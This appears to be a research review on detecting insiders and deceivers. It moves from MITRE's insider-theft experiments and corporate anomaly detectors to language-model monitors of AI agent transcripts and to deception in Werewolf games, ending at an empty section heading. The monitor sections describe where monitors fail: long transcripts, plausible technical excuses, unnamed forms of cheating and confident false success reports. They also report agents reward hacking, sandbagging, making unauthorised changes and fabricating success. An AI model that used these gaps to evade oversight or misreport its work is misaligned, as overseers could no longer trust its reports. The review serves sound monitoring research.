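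Insiders are hard to detect because they seldom need to break a rule. As Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009) point out in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*, even well-designed access controls can't stop a thief whose job requires access to the documents. Researchers also learn little from real cases, because companies that have lost documents are reluctant to share details and published accounts seldom describe what the thief did on a computer. Even a complete log of one theft would be of limited use without comparable logs from honest colleagues, and an experiment can supply both.

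### Thieves and honest employees on the same task

*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of 61 MITRE employees, including administrative, technical and managerial staff. The participants agreed to be monitored because they believed they were testing software that protects against keystroke logging. The person who ran the sessions did not know the hypotheses either, so the experiment was double-blind.

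The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a malicious or a benign role. Both roles began with the same financial hardship. In the malicious role, the participant had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere on the condition that they bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, the participant had to research a topic for a high-profile team and would earn a promotion and a pay rise for exceptional work. Everyone had 10 hours over seven days to search the company's internal network and the internet on a monitored laptop, then handed in their findings on a CD. After interviewing the participants, the researchers excluded a few who had not done the task properly or had guessed its purpose.

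The malicious users ran more searches, downloaded as many documents on the topic as they could find and handed over most of them whole. They delivered 375 MB on average, compared with 69 MB for the benign users, who collected less and spent their time organising it. The malicious users also split the work into more sessions, with more logons and logoffs. Caputo and colleagues took this as a sign that they were trying to avoid notice, but a monitor could count the extra logons and logoffs.

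A few extreme participants are unlikely to explain the difference in volume. An ordinary CD holds about 700 MB, so if each person handed in one, at least 48% of the malicious users must have delivered more than the benign average. But Caputo and colleagues do not report how much people varied within each group, so we cannot calculate an effect size or an AUROC.

The deceivers were the more anomalous group, which counts against the suspicion that anomaly-based monitors flag anxious honest people and miss deceivers. Both roles came with the same hardship and a strong incentive, so about the same share of each group should have been under strain. Under the scoring model, the whole difference between the groups is then due to deceit.

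However, participants faced little real pressure. They only read that they were short of money, and the malicious ones knew they were taking part in a study, so they had no reason to fear prison. Nobody measured how anxious participants were. The experiment therefore did not compare frightened honest employees with calm thieves, the comparison that matters most for inversion.

The two roles also rewarded different work, since a new employer who wants inside information will accept unsorted documents, while a team leader wants an analysis. Real thieves probably have the same reason to take everything and sort it later, so the difference may well exist outside the laboratory. But an auditor or a lawyer preparing for a trial may also have to collect documents in bulk, and an honest researcher close to a deadline may not have time to organise anything.

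### Larger experiments and a blunt verdict

MITRE ran two larger experiments, each with 150 employees on a live corporate network. In 2018, on-site participants searched for and collected sensitive information. In 2021, remote participants did the same and then sent the information outside the company. According to MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), the 2021 experiment had three groups. Benign participants sent the information to a government customer as part of their job, and malicious participants sent it to a competitor. Participants in the third group had the same malicious assignment and were experts in attacking or defending computer systems.

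The researchers recorded the participants' computer activity during the task and in the weeks before and after it, collecting more than 10 terabytes of data. They also interviewed the participants about their decisions. The 50 experts are the closest match in these experiments to composed deceivers, although technical skill is not the same as composure. MITRE's public summaries do not compare how often monitors would have caught the experts and the other thieves.

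MITRE's *Malicious Insiders' Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes an experiment with 150 participants (UAM is user activity monitoring, which records what people do on their computers). As in the first experiment, thieves and honest employees searched for and collected information differently. The paper reports statistically significant indicators, most of which worked for both office and remote staff. But MITRE also concluded that anomaly detection was "not helpful for detecting insider risk". It concluded the same about software that looks for sensitive data leaving the company and about methods designed for outside attackers.

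Detection is difficult partly because honest and malicious employees often do the same things. According to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, the rest of the workforce used some of the thieves' techniques every day for legitimate work. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) adds that many of the techniques broke no rule. Many ways of removing data appeared in the logs, but the researchers found it hard to tell malicious from honest use. They advise organisations to focus on risky behaviour before the data leaves.

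They also advise against treating work outside normal hours as a sign of risk, unless it is egregious. This advice protects strained honest employees in particular, because people often work late when a project is in trouble. Maloof and Stephens (2007) describe the same problem in *elicit*, an earlier MITRE project. For example, when a company sets up a task force in a crisis, its members may suddenly search, browse and print at odd hours.

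The order of participants' activities was also nearly useless for identifying the malicious ones. MITRE generated 5,957,005 sequences from about 8,000 activities it had already identified as possible signs of risk, and only 13 looked potentially useful. Because MITRE compared so many sequences, even those 13 need testing on new people. MITRE recommends looking instead for combinations of particular high-risk activities, in any order.

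An invented example shows why combinations can help. Suppose that in a given week, 5% of honest employees and 40% of thieves do each of three risky acts, independently of the others. Seeing someone do one particular act multiplies by eight the odds that they are a thief. A monitor that flags anyone who does at least two of the three would flag 0.7% of honest employees and 35% of thieves, which multiplies the odds by nearly 50. But the acts may not be independent among honest people. An employee on an urgent project might search widely, download a lot and send files to a customer in the same week. If the acts are linked in this way, the monitor would flag many more honest employees than the calculation suggests.

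### Unusual compared with whom?

In one experiment, thieves took five times as much data as honest employees, but in another, MITRE found anomaly detection unhelpful. A likely explanation is that the experiments compared people doing the same task, whereas a company's anomaly detector has to compare an employee with colleagues who do different jobs, or with the employee's own past work, which may also have been different.

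The two groups in the first experiment differed by 306 MB. If honest people doing the same task vary with a standard deviation of 200 MB, this gives an effect size of about 1.5 and an AUROC of about 0.86. If people across a whole company vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 MB, because some of them edit video or move databases, the same 306 MB gives an effect size of about 0.3 and an AUROC of about 0.59. Both standard deviations are invented, but they show how the same difference can become much harder to detect when the comparison group changes.

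The dedicated laptops also helped because they were used only for the task, whereas a real theft may take up a few hours in months of ordinary work. MITRE's preference for particular risky acts fits this explanation, since those acts can be informative even when the total volume of activity is not.

MITRE's public summaries of the later experiments don't give hit rates, false-positive rates or AUROCs, or name the anomaly-detection methods tested. "Not helpful" could therefore mean weak discrimination, low precision or inversion. MITRE's *Media & Publications* says that the insider threat team doesn't publish most of its work because its sponsors' programmes are sensitive and it doesn't want to help adversaries. Those reasons are understandable, but outsiders can't check the verdict without more detail.

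The statistically significant indicators are also hard to judge without error rates. If half of 150 participants were malicious, an effect size of only about 0.32 would be significant. An indicator that weak would catch about 9% of thieves at a 5% false-positive rate, so it would identify thieves hardly better than a nervous appearance identifies liars in the laboratory.

### Detectors on real corporate logs

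Other researchers have published lower error rates for anomaly detectors on real corporate logs than MITRE's verdict would suggest. Real logs rarely contain known thieves, so the researchers insert malicious activity that a "red team" of experts has acted out or designed. They assume everyone else in the logs is honest.

Maloof and Stephens tested a system, ELICIT, on the internal network of a large company. ELICIT had 76 detectors for behavior such as unusually heavy browsing, sensitive search terms and printing on a distant floor, and it combined their alerts into one threat score per user. The red team based its scenarios on public cases, including those of Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, who had both passed polygraph tests. The red team and the developers worked separately, and an intermediary inserted the malicious activity into the logs.

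ELICIT flagged the insiders on 16 of the 19 days they were active, a hit rate of 84%. It also flagged an average of 23 of the 1,548 honest users each day, a false-positive rate of 1.5%, and its AUROC was 0.92. On a day with one active insider, only about 3.5% of the users it flagged would be insiders, but the insider had the highest or second-highest score in the company on 15 of the 19 days. Heavy use alone did not explain these rankings, because the number of recorded events had almost no correlation with the threat score among flagged users.

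Staff in non-technical administrative jobs made up 10% of users but received 39% of the false alarms. ELICIT flagged nearly 6% of them on an average day, compared with 1% of everyone else. Their work involved a lot of activity across many parts of the organisation, which the detectors treated as a sign of theft. Like the awkward honest speakers in the research on demeanor, these employees ordinarily behave in ways that look suspicious, even when they are under no pressure. Maloof and Stephens report that analysts could quickly clear the false alarms by looking at each person's job and history.

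ELICIT missed both days of a scenario in which an employee took software from an internal repository, because nobody had written a detector for that server. Even an anomaly detector depends on what its developers choose to measure.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a later, larger test. It used records from about 5,500 people, with roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A red team added malicious activity to the records of 13 users in September 2012 and six in October. The September additions affected 98 user-days (one person's activity on one day), or about 0.08% of the total. The table compares three of the detectors on the September data.

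| Detector | AUROC | Malicious user-days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector, compared with the user's other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Same detector, compared with all users that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Detector designed for one kind of theft | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The detector with an excellent AUROC of 0.970 still ranked 48 honest user-days among its 50 most suspicious. Analysts would have to review its top 5,000 user-days, or more than 160 a day, to find 72 of the 98 malicious ones. At that cutoff, the hit rate is 73%, the false-positive rate is about 4% and the precision is 1.4%. The detector with the lowest AUROC of the three was the most useful to an analyst with little time. Senator and colleagues had designed it to look for someone who recruits colleagues to steal files and start a rival company. They did not know that the red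 team would use a similar plot. The detector ignored 33 malicious user-days that did not fit its assumptions.

This supports MITRE's preference for detecting particular combinations of risky acts, but not its dismissal of anomaly detection. Even the general anomaly detector's 50 highest-ranked user-days included about 50 times as many malicious ones as a random selection would. The detector also depended on many individually weak signals. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 measures of behaviour that varied least among users, its AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.793.

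Six of the 48 results that Senator and colleagues list have an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. One method predicted each measure of a person's behaviour from the others and flagged people whose behaviour it could not predict. When it used raw counts of activity, its AUROC was 0.287 in September and 0.388 in October, so it tended to rank honest users as more suspicious than the insiders. When it instead used how unusual each count was for the company, the figures were 0.872 and 0.833. With so few insiders, chance may explain part of the difference, but the contrast suggests that whether a monitor ranks honest users as more suspicious can depend on how it measures behaviour as well as on how people behave.

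A detector with a low AUROC can still be useful. Another method scored only 0.301 in September, but five of its 100 highest-ranked user-days were malicious. Its developers designed it to return only high-confidence results, so the order of the rest of its list mattered little.

Inserting malicious activity into the logs makes inversion less likely. Senator and colleagues' red team added thefts on top of users' normal work, so the affected days had extra activity. A real thief might do less ordinary work that day and leave the total unchanged. The logs included honest users under real deadlines and crises, but they couldn't include a real thief's fear or calm because nobody had actually stolen anything.

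### Recent counts of false alarms

Newer systems still produce many false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several detection methods on a widely used synthetic dataset of insider activity. Detectors that learned each user's normal behaviour found 89% of the insiders but raised 291 false alarms a day. Combining the signals into a single risk score reduced false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but the share of insiders found fell to about 46%.

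The same approach did much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contained known activity by a red team. The red team's logins looked like those of honest employees, who logged in to computers they hadn't used before millions of times in the 58 days of data. Detectors for new behaviour fired 32,000 times a day, though this was only about one alarm for every 570 of the roughly 18 million daily events. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) criticises earlier research for reporting AUROCs without accounting for this burden on analysts. The test was also harder than most companies would face, because it used a single type of record, without information about people's jobs or devices.

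Language models can read the messages and documents around an event, which might help them recognise an innocent explanation. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 reviewed 385 synthetic log entries, four of which belonged to an insider threat. It found all four but also flagged 39 of the other 381, so 9% of its flags were correct. In another set of 385 entries that contained no threat, it flagged 45.

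Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, tested ten language models on 51 days of simulated company records. Before any wrongdoing began, most of the models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, flagged 39. In the main test, all ten identified both insiders, a disgruntled employee whose messages became passive-aggressive and a data thief whose messages stayed neutral. The thief's neutral messages did not prevent detection because the models also had records of bulk file copying and other acts.

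Eight of the ten models also blamed an honest employee whose account the thief had taken over. They correctly noticed the strange login and connected it to the thief, but still treated the account's owner as a suspect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared the owner, who had kept working normally on the usual devices while the thief used the account.

But the simulation probably makes detection too easy. Its honest employees normally log in during the morning and sometimes again around midday, while its insiders also work at odd hours. All ten models listed unusual hours as evidence against both insiders and nobody else. MITRE advises against relying on that sign in a real company, where honest people work late too.

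### Worry about money as an indicator

Some of MITRE's current plans would make strain itself part of the assessment. MITRE (2026) lists work on indicators of "psychological financial strain", because the size of a person's debt does not show how much they worry about it. MITRE is also developing evidence-based thresholds to reduce false positives and studying how organisations can monitor "AI employees".

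Measuring worry directly would make the suspicion score depend more on strain. This would help find thieves only if worried employees are more likely to steal. The first MITRE experiment couldn't test whether they are, because it gave everyone the same hardship.

MITRE is also seeking funding to identify signs of coping or resilience that could lower an employee's risk score. This could spare honest people who are handling a difficult period well. But a composed deceiver may also look resilient and get the same reduction.

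## Language models as monitors of AI agents' transcripts

AI agents leave a fuller record than office workers do. The transcript of a run contains the user's instructions, each command the agent issued, each result it received, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote before acting. A second language model can read the whole transcript and score how suspicious it is, using a prompt (written instructions) in which the operator describes what to look for. People then review the runs that score above a threshold. Other monitors read activity inside the agent's model instead of its transcript.

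A monitor's performance can depend heavily on the form of its score. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, compared several score formats on invented transcripts. They measured each monitor by its average hit rate over all the thresholds that flag up to 20% of honest runs, where random scoring would give 10%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 27% when it could answer only yes or no, and about 90% when it scored the runs from 1 to 10.

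A language model is an anomaly-based monitor if its prompt directs it to flag anything suspicious, and a kind of signature detector if the prompt names a forbidden act. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical general prompt. Under this prompt, an agent may open any information available to it, but the red flags include "inconsistent explanations for behavior", unusual timing, backup plans and deliberate underperformance on obvious tasks. An honest agent whose program keeps crashing could show the first three and appear to show the fourth. In the scoring model, a prompt like this risks giving strain a large weight (*a*).

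### Cues that models treat as signs of deceit

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested how well three language models detect human deception in 121 clips from real trials, 320 recordings of people describing someone they liked or disliked, and 1,600 hotel reviews. Given a few labelled examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly classified 80% of the trial clips and 75% of the reviews. It correctly classified only 56% of the personal descriptions, about the same accuracy as human judges in the laboratory.

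The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers and counted the cues they cited. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, cited vagueness for 16 of the personal descriptions and called all 16 deceptive, but 11 were true. Half of all the descriptions were true, so this cue did worse than random guessing would on average, although a result at least that bad would happen by chance about one time in ten. In one of these 11, the speaker complained about a troublesome acquaintance and explained only loosely why they avoided him, as people often do in conversation.

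Hesitation was a better cue in court than in conversation. When Llama cited filler words like "um", it correctly judged 84% of 25 trial clips and 61% of 28 personal descriptions. It wrongly judged some truthful speakers deceptive when they had hesitated. The models tended to treat strong emotion as a sign of honesty, which would count against flagging a speaker, but they also called some genuine expressions of affection deceptive.

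Llama made mistakes in both directions when it cited a review's level of detail as a reason for its verdict. In a sample of 86 such reviews, it called all 67 sparse ones fake, though 13 were genuine, and called the other 19 genuine, though seven were fake. It still classified 77% of the sample correctly. A model's stated reasons may differ from whatever produced its answer, so these counts are only a rough guide to how it judges.

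Monitors of AI agents seem to rely on different cues. Storf and colleagues read their best monitors' explanations and found that those for successful detections often cited needlessly complicated code, odd special cases in a program, or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did. These are traces of the act itself, like the bulk copying in the MITRE experiments, and they contribute to b, the weight a monitor gives to deceit. The monitors often missed agents that gave a plausible technical reason for a harmful step, as a composed deceiver might.

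One of the prompts that Storf and colleagues refined by studying errors includes an instruction not to treat "polished work" as a sign of scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative). With earlier versions, the monitor had presumably flagged honest agents because their work was too polished, which is the opposite of flagging them for being anxious.

### Long transcripts and suspicious monitors

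*Paranoid Monitors* reports an experiment using a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's email, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The researchers made pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent made a payment that broke the user's instructions. They used four kinds of violation and lengthened the runs by inserting unrelated searches of email and files. The longest runs exceeded 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 37,000 English words.

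Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored the runs from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the violating runs minus that of the honest ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank as the runs grew longer and was close to zero beyond 50,000 tokens. For two of the four kinds of violation, the gap was small at every length.

The experiment is much better evidence for weak discrimination than for inversion. The paper's results section reports only that the gap between the scores of honest and violating runs falls to about zero. The abstract makes the stronger claim that honest runs scored higher than violating ones beyond 30,000 tokens, which would be inversion, but the raw averages appear only in appendix charts, without printed values or a statistical test of the difference.

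The design also makes inversion unlikely. Both runs in a pair contain the same clutter, so its effect on the score should cancel out. The honest run would score higher on average only if the forbidden payment made a run look less suspicious. With 20 runs for each combination of length and position, a small inversion could also be due to chance.

The researchers padded the honest agents' records with irrelevant searches after the agents had completed the task, so the agents themselves were not under strain. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues attribute the high scores of honest runs to overload in the monitor, which loses track of the facts and rates runs as suspicious by default. Padding alone may not explain this, because the gap collapsed most for two kinds of violation, and inserted material made up 58% of the longest runs for one but only 6% for the other.

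Monitors can also miss more when a transcript is long. Kezhendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, cites a study by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A long stretch of honest work therefore helps hide a later violation, whether or not length also makes monitors more suspicious of honest agents.

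*Paranoid Monitors* proposes a remedy that separates finding facts from judging them. One model reads the transcript as a neutral record-keeper and extracts the facts relevant to a given rule, such as whom the user asked the agent to pay and whom the agent paid. A second model sees only this short list of facts and gives the suspicion score. For most kinds of violation, the gap in the longest runs rose from about zero to more than 1.5 points.

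This takes an extra model call and a separate set of extraction instructions for each kind of violation, so someone must know in advance what to look for, as with signature detection. The comparison was also uneven, because the ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious, while the two-stage monitor was given the specific rule to check. Its extraction instructions also stated that the transcript was synthetic test material. Some of the improvement may come from these hints rather than from the two-stage design.

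Neutral extraction also has drawbacks. The ledger sometimes made a violation look so ordinary that the judge gave it a low score, and the weakest model gained little from the method on complex cases. But the method prevented many refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess 80% to 100% of the runs for one kind of violation, apparently because it treated the request as one for help with a crime. If the extracting model still refuses, the judge's instructions require the maximum suspicion score, so an honest run could receive that score merely because it contains alarming material.

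### Tests in which monitors do well

Other tests give a much better picture of transcript monitors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT from 10,919 transcripts of software and research tasks by 21 models. It contains 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which means passing a task's test or scoring rule without doing the task, and 1,505 runs in which METR told a model to underperform deliberately (often called sandbagging) or do something similar, such as refuse certain tasks.

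The monitors read each transcript in chunks and scored it from 0 to 10. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best hit rate was 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, these AUROCs correspond to effect sizes of about 2.5 and 1.9, compared with 0.27 for nervous appearance in people.

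Such monitors can still have low precision. If ten of 10,000 runs involve reward hacking, a monitor with these rates would flag about 500 honest runs and nine of the reward-hacking runs. METR estimated that its staff could review the flagged runs during an evaluation if the false-positive rate were about 5%. Anthropic's rate of one or two flags per thousand transcripts suggests that a company with millions of transcripts needs a far stricter threshold. The monitor would then catch a smaller share of reward hacking.

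Some of MALT's honest runs involve agents that are struggling. In one published example, an agent playing a word game finds that no word fits its clues, notes that time is short and starts to guess. Human reviewers checked 1,014 harmless runs, and METR used only reviewed runs to measure the monitors. The low false-positive rate is therefore some evidence that the monitors rarely flag honest agents that are struggling. But METR doesn't report a separate rate for these agents, so they could still account for most of the false alarms.

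The labels are less clear for agents that stop trying. MALT has 32 natural runs in which an agent gave up with ample resources left. METR groups these with sandbagging but warns that such behaviour can be innocent. A strained honest agent could therefore be labelled a deceiver, and flagging it would count as a correct detection. This probably has little effect on the overall result, because there are far more instructed runs.

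Some of the instructed agents feigned confusion while deliberately underperforming. Judged by observable signs, they were strained rather than composed deceivers, though the apparent strain was part of the deception. METR also considers many of the instructed examples obvious. It found the natural reward hackers through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the data may be missing hackers that looked ordinary.

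The monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its program, but OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised its legitimate improvements. Reading the agents' written reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in code. Monitors did worse at detecting sandbagging without that reasoning, because a deliberate failure can look the same as an honest one.

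Storf and colleagues gave their monitors only the agents' actions. They used language models to write 2,000 example transcripts, some that fitted a written definition of scheming and some that did not. They chose the monitor prompts that worked best on these examples and tested them on 7,500 runs of agents in real software environments. In half of those runs, the agent had secretly completed a harmful side task.

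The monitors selected this way had an average hit rate of 85% to 87% over thresholds that flag up to 20% of honest runs. A one-sentence prompt asking for a suspicion score reached 73.5%. Further optimisation mostly did not help, because an instruction that fixed one kind of mistake also changed the monitor's suspicion scores for every other run and caused new mistakes.

The deceivers in this test were competent, because the researchers excluded the roughly 49% of runs in which an agent received a side task but did not verifiably complete it. A high detection rate on the remaining runs is good evidence that monitors can catch a calm-looking agent by its actions, at least when someone has instructed it to misbehave.

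The test provides less evidence about honest agents under strain. Storf and colleagues classed a run as honest if the agent had no side task, even if it failed at its main one. Some honest runs probably were failures, but nobody marked them. One of the two sets of invented examples kept honest runs only if the agent completed the task and avoided problematic behaviour. The other could include clumsy agents that made accidental errors, which are closer to the cases needed to study strain. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate for these agents.

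*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one harmless response and one violation. The pairs covered unsafe answers and code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and attempts to game a task's rules. Models that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates). OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b seldom flagged harmless responses but missed many violations, while two Llama models flagged harmless responses far more often than most.

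Monitors that were required to quote evidence missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. After training on insecure code, a small model caught all of it with a false-positive rate of 3%, but its miss rate for code that gamed the task's rules rose from 49% to 86%. Training the same model on answers swayed by hints lowered its miss rate to 21% for insecure code and 7% or less for everything else, but it then flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses, depending on the category.

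This benchmark contains almost no honest failures. The harmless half of a pair is typically secure code, a safe answer or a correct solution. In the pairs with misleading hints, the harmless answer is always correct and the other is always wrong, so a monitor could do well just by checking the answer. These results don't measure how it would treat an honest agent that got the answer wrong.

### Cheating or just failing?

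Kezhendirane treated honest failures as a separate group. An AI agent had to match orders with delivery records and saw a score for the share of orders marked complete. It could raise the score without doing the work, for example by marking an order complete with no evidence, but ordinary mistakes could also leave the score too high. Kezhendirane replayed each run to check whether the agent had used one of two known forms of cheating, and registered the analysis plan before collecting the data.

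Of 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, 14 were attempts to cheat, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. The other two were excluded. The table shows how often each monitor flagged each kind of run. The checklist prompt names two forbidden acts. With the two-question prompt, the monitor answers separately whether the task was done and whether the score was manipulated. The AUROC compares the attempts to cheat only with honest failures whose scores overstated their progress.

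| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, checklist | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two questions | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two questions | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt mostly moved the small model between too many false alarms and too many misses. Gemini, which could do the task itself nine times out of ten, separated the groups better, but its AUROC is uncertain because there were only 14 cheats (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). Under the checklist prompt, the small model flagged 10 honest failures when given only the full record, and 20 when also given a list of the changes each action had made. The fixed rules did best because they encoded the forbidden acts directly.

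None of these monitors was inverted, even though the AUROC leaves out the honest successes, which should be the easiest runs to clear. But the deceivers were probably strained, like the honest agents they were compared with, rather than composed. The agent succeeded in only two of ten runs in a separate test of its ability, so the runs in which it cheated were likely going badly too.

A larger set of runs by an even smaller agent shows how much failure adds to suspicion. With the checklist prompt, the Llama monitor flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). If the scores are normally distributed, failure raised suspicion by about a third of a standard deviation. With the two-question prompt, the monitor flagged 30% of failures and 26% of successes, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitor's main fault was that it often flagged honest agents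 whether they failed or succeeded.

Monitors may be more likely to flag honest runs that are more erratic. Twelve runs ended without a submission, nine because the agent's output was malformed and three because it ran out of steps. None involved cheating, but the Llama monitor flagged eight. Twelve runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they are the closest examples in these studies to an honest agent that visibly breaks down.

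Kezhendirane also tested a form of cheating that no prompt named. A scripted agent completed extra orders that nobody had asked for, which raised the completed share while required orders remained unfinished. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs with any of the four combinations of prompt and evidence. It mentioned the extra work in 82 of its 100 explanations but did not treat it as manipulation.

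With one of those combinations, Gemini flagged seven of 25 comparable honest failures (28%) and none of the cheating runs, which is inversion at the threshold. If cheating runs and honest failures were equally likely to be flagged, all seven flags would fall on honest runs only about once in 200 times. However, this was one combination out of four, and a single script produced all the cheating. The honest runs also overstated their progress more than the cheating runs did, which may have made them look worse. The result shows that a capable monitor can fail to flag orderly cheating while flagging honest mistakes, but not how often this happens.

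The small Llama monitor flagged all the same 25 cheating runs and, when it had only the full record, none of the honest ones. But every explanation it produced included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked that claim might clear a run that deserved the flag.

Programming contests are an easier test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) found that GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known cheating on problems with clear rules. Many judges missed cheating on a problem that contained an incorrect test. Kezhendirane notes that the benchmark's hidden tests sometimes classed honest but incorrect programs as cheating, so the runs included honest failures. A strong judge can evidently recognise most of these failures as honest when the task is short and its rules are clear.

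### False alarms, failure and false claims

Monitors designed to detect unsafe actions also flag many safe runs. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and dataset. In each combination, 39% to 58% of the alarms were for safe runs. True and false alarms were mixed at all levels of suspicion, so raising the threshold would not have separated them.

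The resulting precision of 42% to 61% is higher than in the earlier examples, but it would be lower in real work, where unsafe runs are probably much rarer than in these tests.

Yan and colleagues trained a program to put likely false alarms first in the review queue. The verified safe runs available for training were all ones that the monitor had not flagged, and these may differ from the safe runs that it flags. Similarly, a test that fills its honest group with clean, successful runs can show how a monitor treats calm honest agents without showing how it treats strained ones.

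*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) let the team that built the test include harmless models designed to provoke false accusations, so auditors who suspected every odd model would do badly. Researchers could test transcript monitors the same way, using honest agents that run out of time, change their plans or fail repeatedly.

Failure may also be a real warning sign. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined failures of coding assistants and found that agents unable to complete complex tasks often made unauthorised changes or falsely claimed success. Bug fixing accounted for 155 unauthorised modifications, 76 cases of deception and 60 of fabrication. If failing agents deceive more often than successful ones, k is greater than h in the scoring model. But these counts cover only things that went wrong, so they do not show what share of struggling agents stayed honest.

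Language models are not very good at spotting when an agent falsely reports success. Kezhendirane describes a 2026 study by Advani in which no language-model judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on one benchmark or 0.54 on another. The judges relied on surface features, such as a confident closing statement or the number of actions, instead of checking what had changed. An agent that ends a failed run with a calm, confident report may therefore pass, whether it is deceiving the user or mistaken.

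One way to protect honest agents is to tell the monitor to prefer an innocent explanation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents with AI systems, instructed its classifier to assume ordinary error when uncertain and scored incidents lower when error was at least as plausible as scheming. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files, for example, may have misunderstood the request. This rule should reduce false accusations against agents that struggle, but it also clears any deceiver whose actions look like a mistake. The innocent explanation will probably become less plausible for some behaviour as models become more capable, according to the study.

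## How AI agents talk when they deceive in hidden-role games

When an agent reports success after a failed run, observers often can't tell whether it is lying or mistaken. Researchers largely avoid this problem by having language models play games in which some players must mislead the rest. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly wolves. Each night the wolves choose someone to kill, and each day the survivors talk and vote to expel a suspect. The wolves know each other, while ordinary villagers know only their own role and must infer everyone else's. In *Among Us*, the deceivers are impostors who kill crewmates while pretending to do the same chores.

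The experimenter knows every player's role and has a full record of what everyone said. Other players keep accusing the honest players and may vote them out, so the honest players are more useful for studying strain than the successful agents in many tests of transcript monitors.

### Wolves compared with ordinary villagers

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf that 12 language models played in an online competition. Each game had 12 players: three ordinary wolves, a "wolf king" with an extra power, four ordinary villagers, and four villager-side players with special abilities, including the seer, who learns one player's side each night.

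A text classifier can seem to detect lies when it is only picking up on players' special roles. A simple classifier distinguished wolves from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but it also distinguished ordinary villagers from special players on the same honest side with 90% accuracy. Seers, for example, talk about their inspections, which villagers don't make. Cui and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves and 1,791 by ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the length of each statement and the model that produced it.

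Three raters who spoke Chinese and knew the game scored 392 of these statements on scales from 0 to 3, without knowing the speakers' roles.

| What the raters scored | Wolves minus villagers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompensation (excessive defensive explanation) | +0.42 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Trust performance (presenting oneself as reliable or fair) | +0.32 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Self-reference | +0.26 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
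| Emotional overload | +0.19 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Hollow appeals (to loyalty or trust instead of evidence) | +0.08 | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Certainty projection (confidence with little basis) | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.03 |

Of these measures, overcompensation and emotional overload are the closest to visible strain. Wolves scored slightly higher on both than honest players who were also under suspicion, which is evidence against inversion.

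The signal is weak, however. The widths of the intervals imply effect sizes of roughly 0.28 for emotional overload and 0.58 for overcompensation, or AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.66. The effect for emotional overload is about the same size as the one for nervous appearance in people. If the scores were normally distributed, an overcompensation threshold that flagged 5% of villagers' statements would flag about 14% of wolves' statements.

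Even these figures may be somewhat too high, because the list of measures favours signs that wolves show. Cui and colleagues kept four of the six measures after two language models had scored wolves higher on them in an earlier analysis of the same competition. They describe the selection as exploratory.

### Counting words

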